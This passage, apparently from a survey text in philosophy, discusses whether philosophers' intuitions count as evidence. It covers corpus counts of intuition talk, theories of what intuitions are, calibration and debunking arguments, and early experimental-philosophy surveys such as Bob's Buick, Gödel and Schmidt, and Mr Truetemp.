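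Ashton and Mizrahi used their counts to test the idea that intuition talk is only a verbal habit. If it were, they reasoned, its frequency should have little or nothing to do with the frequency of appeals to intuition. They calculated a correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two quantities rise and fall together in exact proportion, 0 when there is no such relation, and −1 when one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. The coefficient was 0.67 by decade from 1800 to 2009. JSTOR holds few philosophy publications from before the 1870s, so they also looked at the later period alone and found coefficients of 0.96 by decade and 0.91 by year. They concluded that philosophers who talk about intuitions generally do appeal to them, but acknowledged that a correlation alone doesn't establish why two things are related.

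These high correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because two quantities that both rise over a long period tend to correlate strongly. *Population Size Predicts Lexical Diversity, but so Does the Mean Sea Level* reports strong correlations between a country's population and the variety of words in its books, for seven of the eight kinds of language examined. One could easily invent a theory to explain them, but mean sea level also predicts that variety. In Andow's figures, the shares of philosophy and zoology articles with intuition talk correlate at about 0.94 over eleven decades (taking philosophy's share in the 1940s as 34.2%), though zoologists' vocabulary is not evidence of how philosophers argue.

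A better test would compare the changes from one period to the next. Suppose one expression appears in 10, 12, 16, 18 and 22% of articles in five successive decades, and another in 5, 9, 11, 15 and 17%. The two series correlate at 0.97. But the first rises by 2, 4, 2 and 4 points while the second rises by 4, 2, 4 and 2, so the changes correlate at −1. Ashton and Mizrahi don't report how the changes correlate. Their yearly figures don't solve the problem, because they contain the same long upward trend. If articles grew longer, both expressions would also appear in more of them.

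Even a well-established link would support their conclusion only if "it seems that" really marks an appeal to intuition. Sometimes it does. In 1966 the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe published a very short note on an argument that if something results from your not doing one thing, it results from whatever you do instead. She wrote that this "does not seem right on the face of it", and stopped there. But another of Ashton and Mizrahi's examples is Sidgwick's sentence about what "commonly seems to be meant" when people tell a man to trust his conscience. Sidgwick was cautiously interpreting other people's words, not reporting that a moral claim seemed true to him. Similarly, someone who writes "it seems that the train is late" may just be unsure. Ashton and Mizrahi acknowledge that their result depends on treating such phrases as good indicators of appeals to intuition. To check, somebody would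 have to read a sample of the passages and count how many give the way something seems as a reason.

### Intuition talk as hedging

The word "intuitively" may often be a sign of caution. Linguists call an expression a hedge if it makes a claim vaguer, as "sort of" does in "well-being sort of benefits from a temperate climate", or if it weakens the writer's commitment to the claim. Hedges of the second kind are called shields. Andow (2017), in *Intuition-Talk*, proposes that "intuitively" is usually a shield in sentences like "intuitively, my well-being benefits from a temperate climate". He also lists "it seems that" as a hedge. If he is right about both expressions, they could have become more common together because academics were writing more cautiously, without any change in how often philosophers appealed to intuition.

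Some evidence suggests that academics did start to shield more of their claims. Andow cites a study of medical journals in which shielding rose from about three to about six instances per hundred words between 1930 and 1995, while hedging overall became slightly less common. Other studies have found philosophers among the heaviest users of hedges. This fits a general rise in intuition talk, but the medical study covers only one field, and the match in timing is open to the same objection as the correlations above.

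Andow defends philosophers against the complaint that their intuition talk is a "verbal virus". He argues that even if the word adds nothing to a sentence's meaning, it can make the writer more polite and humble, and that readers can challenge an "intuition" more easily than a flat assertion. He considers the objection that "Intuitively, it's going to rain" doesn't mean the same as "I think it's going to rain", and replies that the word can have its own meaning and still serve as a hedge.

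That reply also matters for the question of evidence, because a speaker can hedge and give a reason at the same time. A witness who says the light looked red to her is being careful, but she is also telling the jury why she believes it was red. A philosopher who writes "intuitively, Smith does not know" may be hedging, giving a reason, or both, and we can't tell which from the sentence alone.

Researchers who have looked at actual uses have found few clear hedges. In Andow's sample of articles, only about 2% of the uses in linguistics and law were obviously hedges, as were a couple of uses in finance and none in psychology. He counted conservatively, and a specialist might recognise more. But if the true figures are close to these, hedging can't explain much of the rise in those fields.

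Bordonaba-Plou (2024), in *Intuition Talk and Reasoning Markers*, raises a similar doubt about philosophy. He collected forty papers on disagreements about taste, such as when one person says that liquorice is delicious and another denies it. The papers contained 552 instances of intuition talk, or about one in every 700 words. Only 23% of these were "intuitive" or "intuitively", the natural words for hedging. Most of the rest were the nouns "intuition" and "intuitions", which usually referred to a particular intuition, such as that neither person has made a mistake.

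*An Analysis of the Centrality of Intuition Talk* (Bordonaba-Plou 2021), an earlier study of the same papers, found that the verbs most characteristic of the discussion were "explain" and "account for". Philosophers in the discussion typically favoured a theory because it accounted for an intuition, or criticised one because it did not. This looks much more like using intuitions as evidence than like hedging. However, the count for "explain" includes "explain away", and a philosopher who explains an intuition away gives a reason not to trust it. The topic is also unusually favourable to the study's conclusion, because the puzzle about taste starts from the intuition that two people can disagree without either being wrong.

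## Theories of why intuitions might be evidence, from 1980

Kripke called intuitive content "very heavy evidence" but did not explain why it should be evidence. In the decades after his book appeared in 1980, some philosophers tried to explain why, and others argued that no explanation exists. They also disagreed about what kind of mental state an intuition is, which affects how good a source of evidence intuitions could be and how many people have them.

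### Opinions, inclinations and seemings

David Lewis gave the simplest account in 1983, when he wrote that "our 'intuitions' are simply opinions". Some are general and some particular, and people hold some more firmly than others. This account requires no new kind of mental state, since everyone agrees that people have beliefs. It also fits the fact that people usually believe what they find intuitive.

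But people believe many things that nobody would call intuitions, such as that they are hungry. Kirk Ludwig therefore suggested in 2007 that an intuition is a belief that someone forms solely because they are competent with the concepts involved. This excludes the belief that one is hungry, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it may also make intuitions infallible, depending on how much competence requires.

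A worse problem for any account of this kind is that a claim can still seem true to someone who has stopped believing it. One example is the naive comprehension axiom, which says that for every property there is a set of exactly the things that have it, such as the set of red things or the set of prime numbers. Bertrand Russell showed that the axiom is false. Some sets are not members of themselves (the set of cups is not a cup). If the axiom were true, there would be a set of all the sets that are not members of themselves. If that set is a member of itself, then it is one of the sets that are not. If it is not a member of itself, then it qualifies for membership, so it is. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so there can be no such set.

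In *The Incoherence of Empiricism*, his part of a 1992 symposium with P. F. Strawson, George Bealer reports that the axiom still seems true to him although he does not believe it. He also believes many theorems because he has seen the proofs, although they seem to him neither true nor false. He would refuse to use the axiom in a proof, so it is hard to see what it would mean to say that he secretly still believes it.

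Peter van Inwagen proposed in 1997 that some intuitions are tendencies that make a belief attractive to us without bringing us to accept it. This fits the example well, since a logician can feel drawn to the axiom and resist it. Timothy Williamson wrote in 2007 that when he thinks about Gettier's story, he is aware only of a "conscious inclination to believe" the usual verdict. Nimtz (2010) combines this idea with Lewis's, holding that someone who has an intuition either believes the claim or is inclined to believe it.

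Not every inclination to believe something is an intuition in the philosophers' sense. Somebody who badly wants to win the lottery, for example, may feel inclined to believe that this week's ticket will win. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux, in *Intuitions Are Inclinations to Believe* (2009), accept that only some inclinations are intuitions. They reply that calling intuitions inclinations is still informative, just as it is informative to classify the platypus as a mammal even if one can't say exactly what kind of mammal it is.

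Ernest Sosa's 1998 account defines an intuition as a disposition to believe a claim merely because one understands it. Understanding the claim that my ticket will win does not dispose me to believe it, so the lottery example is no longer a problem. Bealer objected that people keep their dispositions while thinking about other things. A logician driving home in heavy traffic is still disposed to believe the axiom on understanding it, but is not having an intuition about sets. Sosa's account can avoid this objection by requiring that the person be thinking of the claim at the time. Philosophers still disagree about whether there is also a conscious experience that explains why the person is disposed to believe the claim.

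Bealer thinks an intuition is a distinct kind of mental state, which he calls an intellectual seeming. His example is one of De Morgan's laws, that if at least one of two claims is true, they are not both false. Someone new to the law may not see at first that it is true, but after a moment they see that it has to be (if Ann or Ben is at home, they can't both be out). Bealer contrasts this with a hunch about which of someone's hands holds a coin. The hunch vanishes when the hand opens, but the comprehension axiom, which says that every condition defines a set, still seems true after Russell's proof that it leads to a contradiction. Michael Huemer and Elijah Chudnoff hold similar views, though Chudnoff prefers to say that an intuition presents its content to a person as true.

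Williamson can't find any experience of an intellectual seeming in himself. He also points out that philosophers call it counterintuitive to deny that there are mountains, although we learn that there are mountains by looking. Defenders of intellectual seemings can reply that "counterintuitive" here just means contrary to something we have excellent reason to believe. That seems right, and it is another reason not to treat every use of the word as a sign of an intellectual seeming.

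The paradox therefore counts against Lewis, but inclinations and seemings can both survive a change of belief, so it doesn't settle which of them an intuition is. In his 2026 paper, Knobe has conflicting reactions to the woman who sings to herself after midnight, and either account could describe them. It would be odd to hold both opinions about her, but not to feel drawn both ways. The rest of the dispute depends on what philosophers notice when they introspect, and Bealer and Williamson report different things.

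The choice matters greatly for whether other people have intuitions. If Lewis is right, everybody has them all the time, but then calling a claim an intuition means only that somebody believes it. Bealer's account makes intuitions a distinctive source of evidence but harder to find, because he requires their content to seem necessary. The thought that a house will fall if undermined does not count, because it doesn't seem that the house must fall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this requirement may be too strict, since people who have never thought about necessity can presumably have intuitions. One remedy is to require only that the claim would seem necessary to them if they considered whether it was. Even so, a lay person who ticks "Smith does not know" may or may not have had an intellectual seeming, and such seemings might be rare outside philosophy.

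Inclinations to believe are presumably common, but it is unclear why an inclination to believe something should be a reason to believe it. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux think that intuitions move people to accept claims without being evidence for them.

Most of these philosophers do exclude claims that seem true only because of conscious reasoning. Talbot (2009) explains why in *Psychology and the Use of Intuitions in Philosophy*. Suppose Ana thinks Smith lacks knowledge only because she has reasoned that he counted the wrong man's coins. Her reasoning may be good evidence, but if she adds that it seems to her that he lacks knowledge, she is counting the same evidence twice.

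### Arguments for trusting intuitions

Bealer's best-known argument is that nobody can reject intuitions without relying on them. He aims it at empiricism, which he defines as the view that only experience and observation give us evidence to start from. In practice, he says, empiricists consult their intuitions to decide what counts as an observation, a theory or a good explanation. If those intuitions are unreliable, the errors will spread through everything the empiricist goes on to believe. Someone with astigmatism can use other observations to correct mistakes about shape, but no further observation will help a person who is wrong about what an observation is. If the intuitions are reliable, then presumably so is the intuition that intuitions are evidence, and empiricism is false.

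He adds that, by the empiricist's own standard, nobody is justified in believing that only observations are evidence. Nobody has observed that this is true, and natural scientists don't need the principle to explain what they observe.

Talbot objects to the second half of the dilemma. A generally reliable source can be unreliable about one subject, and that subject might be intuitions themselves. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux reply on the sceptic's behalf that it is legitimate to borrow an opponent's assumptions to show that they lead to problems. That is fair, but the sceptic still needs some reason to trust the rules of inference used to show this. A sceptic who then recommends experiments instead also relies on a view about what counts as good evidence.

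Bealer's argument works against someone who rejects every intuition. It does much less to defend the method of cases, since a critic can accept elementary intuitions about logic and evidence and still distrust verdicts about Smith or the surgeon.

Bealer has another argument for counting those verdicts as evidence. We dismiss tea leaves as evidence because one reader's readings are inconsistent, other readers don't corroborate them, and events don't confirm them. He thinks intuitions about cases do much better. A person's intuitions are mostly consistent, and many apparent conflicts disappear when someone fills in the details. Suppose a driver sees what look like sheep in a field, and there is a sheep in the field. Most people would say the driver knows there is. They change their minds on hearing that the animals in view are white poodles and the one real sheep is hidden behind them. The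 two verdicts don't conflict, because they are about different situations.

Bealer also says that other people corroborate our intuitions. In 1998 he called the agreement among people's intuitions about concrete cases "one of the most impressive general facts about human cognition". Experimental philosophers began testing this factual claim with surveys in 2001.

On confirmation, Bealer says that observation seldom conflicts with intuition because the two are mostly about different things. But a tea-leaf reader who made only untestable claims would avoid conflict in the same way. Bealer considers a similar case, a political authority whose pronouncements are consistent, unopposed and carefully untestable. He thinks we could still dismiss the authority because, intuitively, its pronouncements are a less basic source of evidence than experience, while intuitions are no less basic than experience.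 His defence of intuition therefore relies on an intuition about which sources are basic.

George Bealer tried to explain why intuitions are evidence in *A priori knowledge and the scope of philosophy* (1996), where he argued that they must have a necessary, though qualified, connection with the truth. He based this connection on what it takes to have a concept. In a 1998 essay, he imagines a woman who starts using the word "multigon" for figures such as pentagons and octagons but has never considered whether a triangle is a multigon. Suppose she fully understands her concept and thinks about the question in good conditions. A triangle will then seem to her to be a multigon if the concept covers every closed figure with straight sides, but not if it covers only figures with five or more sides. If she got this wrong even in the best conditions, we would conclude that she had a different concept.

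This is persuasive about multigons but harder to apply to knowledge. Many people may use the word "know" well enough for daily life without fully understanding the concept. We can't identify those who do understand it by checking whether they give the right verdict on Smith, because the right verdict is what we wanted to find out. Talbot adds that even if a full understanding must produce reliable intuitions, it is an empirical question whether philosophers' intuitions come from that source. The theory also has an odd consequence for disagreement. If a careful person still thinks that Smith knows, then either that person or the philosopher doesn't fully understand the concept, or they have different concepts and are not really disagreeing. In the last case, the philosopher has discovered something about one concept of knowledge and can't assume that everybody has it.

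Huemer relies on the more general principle that if something seems true to a person, they have some justification for believing it unless they have reason to doubt it. The principle covers sight and memory as well as intuition, and it fits the way people normally form beliefs. Someone who sees a cup on the table can believe it is there without first establishing that their eyes work.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the only support for the principle is that it fits our intuitions about when people are justified, so it can't provide an independent defence of intuition. This is a limitation, but any attempt to defend our most basic sources of evidence seems to end in a similar circle. For example, nobody can show that sight is reliable without relying on the senses at some point. It is difficult to explain why this circle is acceptable when consulting a crystal ball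 about whether crystal balls are reliable is not.

Talbot also thinks that sight is in a better position than intuition because we know more about when it misleads us, for example when we are very tired or the object is far away. We know that intuitions about infinite sets often go wrong, but we have no comparable account of when intuitions in general do. This is compatible with Huemer's principle, which allows for reasons to doubt, but it suggests that such reasons may be easier to find for intuitions than for sight.

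One such reason is disagreement. Richard Feldman describes two people with equally good eyesight looking at the same scene, where one seems to see something and the other does not. Feldman thinks that if they discover this and each trusts the other to be honest, both should suspend judgment. If the same holds for intuitions, people who accept Huemer's principle have good reason to find out what seems true to others, because what they learn could remove their initial justification.

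### The demand for calibration

Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, observes that philosophers adjust theories to intuitions much as scientists adjust theories to observations. He argues that the resemblance fails at an important point. When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, his critics could reasonably ask whether the telescope had produced them. The way to answer was to point the telescope at objects of known size and distance and see what distortions it introduced, or in other words to calibrate it. To do this for intuitions about knowledge, we would need some other way of telling who knows what. A complete theory of knowledge might provide one, but then we would no longer need the intuitions. Cummins concludes that intuition "can be calibrated only when it is not needed". The argument runs as follows:

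1. We are justified in believing what a source indicates only if we have independent justification for thinking the source reliable.
2. We have no independent justification for thinking intuitions reliable.
3. Therefore we are not justified in believing what our intuitions indicate.

The usual reply is that premise 1 would rule out every source of evidence, since whatever we used to check a source would itself need checking. Irikefe, in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, gives the example of an eye test. The optician relies on her own eyesight to run the test, and if another optician has tested her, he relied on his. Brian Weatherson had pointed out that we can check one sense against another, and Irikefe answers that the other senses are uncalibrated too. That answer is too quick, because sight and touch would be very unlikely to agree so often about where a cup is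 if both were unreliable. We have much less of this kind of support for intuitions about knowledge or justice.

Jonathan Weinberg and four colleagues proposed a more reasonable demand in 2012. We can trust a thermometer at temperatures where nobody has tested it if it was accurate at several others and we understand how mercury expands. We could likewise trust intuitions about difficult cases if we knew that they were accurate in some easier ones and had a theory of how they work that covered both. Weinberg and colleagues thought that everyday judgments might be accurate enough, but that nobody yet had a theory that would justify extending that trust to philosophical cases.

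Irikefe thinks there is a theory that explains why intuitions might be evidence. He argues that people judge philosophical cases with the same abilities they use to judge who knows what in daily life, so their judgments should remain reliable as long as the case could easily happen. He thinks stories about stopped watches meet this condition, but Swampman, an exact copy of a man that lightning creates by chance in a swamp, does not. He leaves the final decision about any particular case to experiments.

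This is a sensible restriction, but everyday success may not test our judgments about knowledge. Suppose I say that Eva knows when the train leaves, we rely on her, and we catch it. That confirms that Eva was right about the time, but we would also have caught the train if she had read the time off a stopped clock that happened to be correct. Daily life gives us plenty of practice in telling true beliefs from false ones, but it corrects us much less when we confuse knowledge with a belief that is true by luck, and Gettier cases depend on that difference. Experiments can show that people agree about the stopped clock, but they could agree because they all make the same mistake.

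A further difficulty is that the success of some intuitions supports others only to the extent that they are alike, as Cohnitz and Häggqvist (2009) point out in *The Role of Intuitions in Philosophy*. If people judge well who knows the train times, that is little reason to trust their judgments about the surgeon.

Avner Baz doubts that judging imaginary cases is like making everyday judgments. If I tell you that Eva knows the time, you may act on it, and you can blame me if you miss the train. Nobody relies in this way on my answer to a philosopher's question about an imaginary person. Irikefe replies with a 2015 study by Guy Kahane and colleagues, in which people who approved of sacrificing one person to save several also tended to be more lenient about business misconduct, such as padding an expense account by $3,000 a year. The correlation was modest (0.25), and the misconduct was also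 just described on a questionnaire, so the study links judgments about described cases to each other, not to anything people did at work.

Cummins's original argument therefore fails, because it holds intuition to a standard that no source of evidence could meet. Weinberg and colleagues set a weaker standard, but many of the verdicts that philosophers care about most still don't meet it.

### Explaining intuitions without their truth

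In 1977 Gilbert Harman drew a contrast between physics and ethics. A physicist sees a trail of vapour in a cloud chamber and judges that a proton has gone by. The best explanation of that judgment includes a proton. Someone else sees children setting fire to a cat and immediately judges that what they are doing is wrong. To explain this judgment, Harman argued, we need only mention the person's upbringing and moral outlook, and not any fact about wrongness. Pust (2001), in *Against Explanationist Skepticism Regarding Philosophical Intuitions*, sets out the argument in this way:

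1. Apart from claims about which judgments she makes, a person is justified in believing only claims that are part of the best explanation of her making those judgments.
2. Moral claims are not part of the best explanation of her making those judgments.
3. Therefore she is not justified in believing any moral claims.

Alvin Goldman extended the idea to metaphysics, the study of what fundamentally exists. He suggested, for instance, that the principle about the heap of sand appeals to us because our minds tend to put things that differ only very slightly into the same category. If that is the whole explanation, the fact that we find the principle plausible is no evidence that it is true. Pust shows that one could make a similar argument about knowledge, which would undermine the verdict on Smith.

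Nicholas Sturgeon replied to Harman by rejecting premise 2. He argued that we often wouldn't have judged an act wrong if it hadn't been wrong, because something else about it would have had to be different, and we would have noticed. If the children had been stroking the cat, nobody would have condemned them. This reply has some force for real events, but it is less clear how it applies to the imaginary surgeon.

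Pust rejects premise 1 instead. It is a claim about when people are justified, and its truth is not part of the best explanation of any judgment. So if premise 1 is true, nobody is justified in believing it. Its defenders also cannot support it by saying that it seems right or that it fits our verdicts about who is justified, because that is the use of intuitions that premise 1 is meant to exclude.

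Pust's reply defeats the argument as stated, but not a more modest version. Several philosophers, including Daniel Korman and Dustin Locke in 2020, have argued that we lose our initial justification for an intuition when we find that we can explain it without supposing it to be true. Similarly, if I learn that my fuel gauge is stuck at "full", I should stop trusting it, whatever my general views about justification.

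The comparison with the gauge has a weak point. I can easily describe a situation in which the tank is empty and the needle still points to "full". But many philosophical claims are supposed to be true in every possible situation if they are true at all, so it is hard to say what we would have believed had they been false. Hartry Field avoided this problem by asking how we could explain the close match between our mathematical beliefs and the truth. Some philosophers answer that it is enough to explain why we have our intuitions. If psychologists can explain why we believe that two and two make four, and two and two could not have made anything else, they argue, there is no further match to explain.

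Knowing why we have a belief, and that it could not have been false, does not seem enough to show that it is right by more than accident. Suppose a child learns her multiplication tables from a poster printed with random numbers, and by chance every answer is correct. Her beliefs could not have been false, and we know why she has them, but it is still an accident that they are right. Defenders of intuition would have to show that we are not in her position, as Bealer's theory of concepts tries to do. Nobody has used this worry about accident to discredit all intuitions without also discrediting the premises of their own argument. Explanations of particular intuitions are more threatening, because a critic can use them while still trusting other intuitions.

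### Evidence about concepts

Goldman thought intuitions could still be evidence. In *Philosophical theory and intuitional evidence* (1998), he and Pust held that a kind of mental state can be a basic source of evidence only if states of that kind reliably indicate that their contents are true. Intuitions meet this condition most easily if they are about the thinker's own concepts, understood as structures in that person's mind. My concept of knowledge helps to cause my verdict on Smith, so the verdict is good evidence of what my concept is like, just as a speaker's judgments are evidence about the rules of a language.

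This view handles both sceptical arguments well. My verdict is evidence about my concept, and the best explanation of the verdict includes that concept. Psychologists can also calibrate such verdicts to some extent by comparing them with how I sort examples or use the word "know" when I am not thinking about philosophy. Moltmann suggested in 2026 that some philosophical notions belong to our knowledge of language, which would give a similar explanation for those notions.

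In *Philosophical intuitions* (2007), Goldman added an argument that philosophers study concepts. They give imaginary cases the same weight as real ones, which would be strange if they were studying a natural phenomenon, as Hilary Kornblith believes they are. A chemist doesn't test a theory of acids on imaginary acids. But this doesn't show that philosophers are studying concepts, because a theory of what knowledge must be in every possible situation also has to fit imaginary cases.

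On Goldman's view, intuitions support much less than many philosophers want. My intuition about the surgeon may reveal how I think about right and wrong, but it gives no direct reason to believe that he would be acting wrongly. As on Hintikka's view, it is also evidence only about my own concept, and I would have to ask other people to find out whether they share it.

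## The first surveys of ordinary people, 2001 to 2012

Naess had asked people for their theories of truth. From 2001, experimental philosophers instead asked for verdicts on particular cases, including some of the most influential in philosophy. Their early results suggested that many people don't share philosophers' verdicts, and that a verdict can depend on something as trivial as which case a person read first.

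### Bob and the Buick

In *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, Weinberg, Nichols and Stich (2001) wanted to test a possibility that Stich had described in 1990, that some people might form beliefs quite differently from Western philosophers and have equally different intuitions about knowledge. These people could test theories against their intuitions, as philosophers do, and arrive at different rules for forming beliefs. Philosophers would then need to explain why anyone should prefer their rules. Critics had answered that such people were fictional.

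The psychologist Richard Nisbett had found that East Asians tend to classify things by overall similarity, while Americans pay more attention to causes. In a Gettier case, a person's belief closely resembles ordinary knowledge, but something is wrong with the evidence that caused it. Weinberg and colleagues therefore expected East Asians to be more likely than Americans to say that the person knows.

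Students at Rutgers University in New Jersey read this story. Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for many years, so Bob thinks she drives an American car. He isn't aware that her Buick was stolen, or that she has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to choose whether Bob "really knows" that Jill drives an American car or "only believes" it.

| Students' background | Really knows | Only believes |
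|---|---|---|
| Western (European ancestry) | 17 (26%) | 49 (74%) |
| East Asian | 13 (57%) | 10 (43%) |
| Indian subcontinent | 14 (61%) | 9 (39%) |

Most Western students gave the philosophers' verdict, while most East Asian and South Asian students did not. But the two Asian groups had only 23 members each, and if two East Asian students had changed their answers, most of that group would have agreed with the philosophers. Weinberg and colleagues had made no prediction about South Asian students, and looked at their answers only after seeing the East Asian result. Later researchers mostly failed to reproduce these differences.

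The statistics also made some of the differences look firmer than they were. Weinberg and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a split at least as unlikely as the one observed if the two groups don't really differ. They instead reported the probability of exactly the observed split, which is smaller. For Western and East Asian students' answers about Bob, the correct figure calculated from their counts is 0.010, not 0.006. This is still well below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

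The result for another of their stories is no longer statistically significant after the correction. In this story, a man at the zoo correctly identifies a zebra, but he couldn't have told it from a cleverly painted mule. Half of the 24 South Asian students said he knows it is a zebra, compared with 31% of the 62 Western students. The printed probability was 0.0499 and the correct one is 0.13, so chance could easily explain the difference. Weinberg and colleagues also tested a version of this story on passers-by in New Brunswick, offering them McDonald's gift certificates for taking part. Among people who had never attended college, 8 of 24 said that the man knows, compared with 4 of 34 among those who had. The correction raises the probability for this comparison from 0.038 to 0.057.

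### Gödel and Schmidt

In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke had attacked the theory that a name refers to whoever best fits the description that speakers associate with it. Most people who have heard of the logician Kurt Gödel know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, a result about the limits of mathematical proof. Kripke asks us to suppose that a man called Schmidt actually proved it, and that his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and received the credit. According to the description theory, people who know nothing else about Gödel are then talking about Schmidt when they say "Gödel". Kripke thought it obvious that they are not, and proposed that a name refers to the person who first received it, through a chain in which each speaker picks up the name from another.

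Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2004), in *Semantics, cross-cultural style*, report that almost all philosophers share Kripke's verdict, including most of his opponents. They gave a version of his case, in English, to 31 Western students at Rutgers and 41 Chinese students at the University of Hong Kong. In the story, John learned in college that Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and has heard nothing else about him. In fact, a man called Schmidt proved it, and Gödel got hold of the manuscript and claimed the credit. They asked the students whether John, when he uses the name "Gödel", is talking about the person who really discovered the proof or the person who got hold of the manuscript.

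The students also judged a parallel story in which Tsu Ch'ung Chih, an astronomer famous for determining the times of the solstices, had stolen the discovery. They scored one point each time they agreed with Kripke. The average was 1.13 out of 2 at Rutgers and 0.63 in Hong Kong, so about 57% of the American answers and 32% of the Chinese ones agreed with him.

Machery and colleagues had predicted this difference because Kripke's theory is about causes and the description theory is about fit. They made the same prediction for two stories in which no real person fits the description. In one, the legend of Attila turns out to have grown from tales about a gentle Polish nobleman. The groups hardly differed on these stories, with averages of 1.23 at Rutgers and 1.32 in Hong Kong. The stories may have been too long, or people everywhere may be reluctant to interpret a speaker as talking about nobody.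 Either way, the difference over Gödel is better supported than the causal-thinking explanation for it. Machery and colleagues also allowed that the two groups might have understood the question differently.

Students within each group also disagreed widely. More than two fifths of the American answers went against a verdict that philosophers had treated as obvious. Machery and colleagues mention an "extreme but very live possibility", that one person may have Kripke's intuition on some occasions and the opposite one on others. Their figures count against this, at least within a single sitting. If students' answers about Gödel had been unrelated to their answers about the astronomer, the standard deviation (spread) of the scores would have been at most about 0.7 in either group. It was 0.88 at Rutgers and 0.84 in Hong Kong, so students must have tended to answer both stories the same way.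 They may have had settled views about names, or they may just have noticed that the stories were similar and wanted to be consistent.

### Mr Truetemp

In 1990 the philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined a Mr Truetemp, who has a tiny device in his head that gives him correct beliefs about the temperature. He doesn't know that the device is there and has never wondered why he has these beliefs. Howard Sankey explains that the case is meant to cast doubt on reliabilism, the theory that whether a belief is justified or counts as knowledge depends on whether a reliable process produced it. The device is reliable, so a reliabilist should say that Mr Truetemp knows the temperature, but Lehrer thought it clear that he does not.

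In the version Weinberg and colleagues used in 2001, a falling rock rewires Charles's brain so that his estimates of the temperature are always right. Charles is unaware of this when he comes to believe it is 71 degrees in his room. Of the students surveyed, 32% of 189 Westerners and 12% of 25 East Asians said he really knows. Most students in both groups agreed with Lehrer, although the East Asians did so more often.

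Weinberg and colleagues suspected that East Asian students cared more than Western students about whether a community approved of or shared a way of forming beliefs. When scientists sent by the elders of the community did the rewiring, the figures were 35% for Western students and 25% for East Asian students. When a meteor gave the ability to every inhabitant of an island, they were 20% and 32%. Only ten Western students judged the island story, so this is very weak evidence that the order of the groups had reversed.

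In 2008, Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg used the story about Charles again, this time to test whether similar people would judge it differently depending on what they had just read. About 220 students at Indiana University rated the claim that Charles knows the temperature from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Students who read his story first gave the claim an average of 2.8. The average was 2.4 among those who had already read a clear case of knowledge, in which Karen, a chemistry professor, learns from a leading journal that mixing two floor disinfectants produces a poisonous gas. It was 3.2 among those who had already read about Dave, who gets a "special feeling" that a coin will land heads, is right about half the time, and happens to be right this time.

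The same belief therefore seemed slightly more like knowledge than not after one story, and less like it after another. (*The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions* (2019) reports failures to replicate this result.) Even if the effect is real, it may not show that anyone's intuition changed, because the groups may have understood the question differently. Simon Cullen suggested in 2010 that people treat a questionnaire as a conversation. Sękowski (2022), in *The concept of intuition in experimental philosophy*, illustrates this with someone who has just said that they don't like jellybeans. If you then ask whether they like sweets, they will probably assume you mean other sweets. Similarly, students who have just rated Karen may think they are being asked how well Charles knows the temperature compared with her. He does badly compared with Karen, a chemist who has read the research, but well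 compared with Dave.

### Universe A

Other early surveys dealt with free will. Philosophers had often claimed that ordinary people are natural incompatibilists, who think that nobody could be free or responsible if earlier events determined everything we do. In 2006 Eddy Nahmias and colleagues found that most people seemed to think the opposite. For example, they tended to say that someone who steals a necklace in a universe where everything is determined does so of their own free will.

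Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe complicated this finding in 2007. They told students at the University of Utah about two universes. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including every human decision. In Universe B, human decisions are an exception. More than 90% of the students thought our universe is more like B. One group then judged whether a person in Universe A could be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86% said no. Another group read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and is attracted to his secretary. He decides that the only way to be with her is to kill his wife and three children, so he sets up a device that burns down the house while he is away. In this group, 72% said he is fully morally responsible. Sytsma and colleagues summarise the result as incompatibilist judgments about abstract descriptions and compatibilist ones about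 concrete behaviour.

These answers contradict each other, since if nobody in Universe A can be fully responsible, Bill can't be. Different students gave them, but if the two groups were alike, at least 58% of the students (86 plus 72, minus 100) would have given both answers if asked each question separately.

Nichols and Knobe suspected that the horror of Bill's crime had affected the answers. When they compared two other concrete cases in a universe like A, 64% of respondents held a rapist fully responsible, but only 23% said the same of a man who cheats on his taxes. This supports their suspicion but doesn't settle which answer expresses what people really think. Anger may have distorted respondents' judgment of the rapist, or the tax case may have been too dull to engage their ordinary sense of responsibility. Philosophers also have to decide which judgments to trust, because they test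 theories of responsibility against both general principles and verdicts about vivid crimes.

### The restrictionist challenge

Alexander and Weinberg (2007), in *Analytic epistemology and experimental philosophy*, distinguish two lessons that philosophers might draw from such surveys. One is that they should go on using intuitions as evidence but collect them more carefully. The other, which Alexander and Weinberg call restrictionist, is that some intuitions should not serve as evidence at all. The restrictionist challenge runs roughly as follows:

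1. Verdicts on some philosophical cases vary with factors such as a person's culture or the order in which they read the cases.
2. These factors have nothing to do with whether the verdicts are true.
3. If verdicts vary with factors that have nothing to do with their truth, some of them must be false, and unless we can tell which, we should not treat any of them as good evidence.
4. We can't yet tell which of these verdicts are false.
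5. Therefore, for now, philosophers should not use verdicts on these cases as evidence.

Premise 3 is too strong as it stands. If changing the order of the stories altered one verdict in fifty, the rest could still be excellent evidence. The argument needs large effects, like the apparent difference over Bob, or some reason to think that small ones indicate a more serious problem. Premise 4 is also open to challenge. In 2010 Jennifer Wright reported an order effect like the one in the 2008 study, but she also found that people were less confident about the cases on which verdicts shifted than about the clear ones. If that holds generally, a philosopher could be wary of hesitant verdicts and rely on the firmer ones.

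The conclusion applies only to the cases researchers have tested and to others likely to give similar results. Stich and Tobia reject general scepticism about intuitions because different psychological mechanisms seem to produce intuitions about different subjects. Evidence that judgments about Charles are unstable is therefore little reason to distrust the judgment that Thomson's surgeon must not cut up his patient.

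Knobe (2021) sorts the early studies into those that compared groups of people and those that changed the situation in which people answered. The two kinds of result threaten different uses of intuitions.

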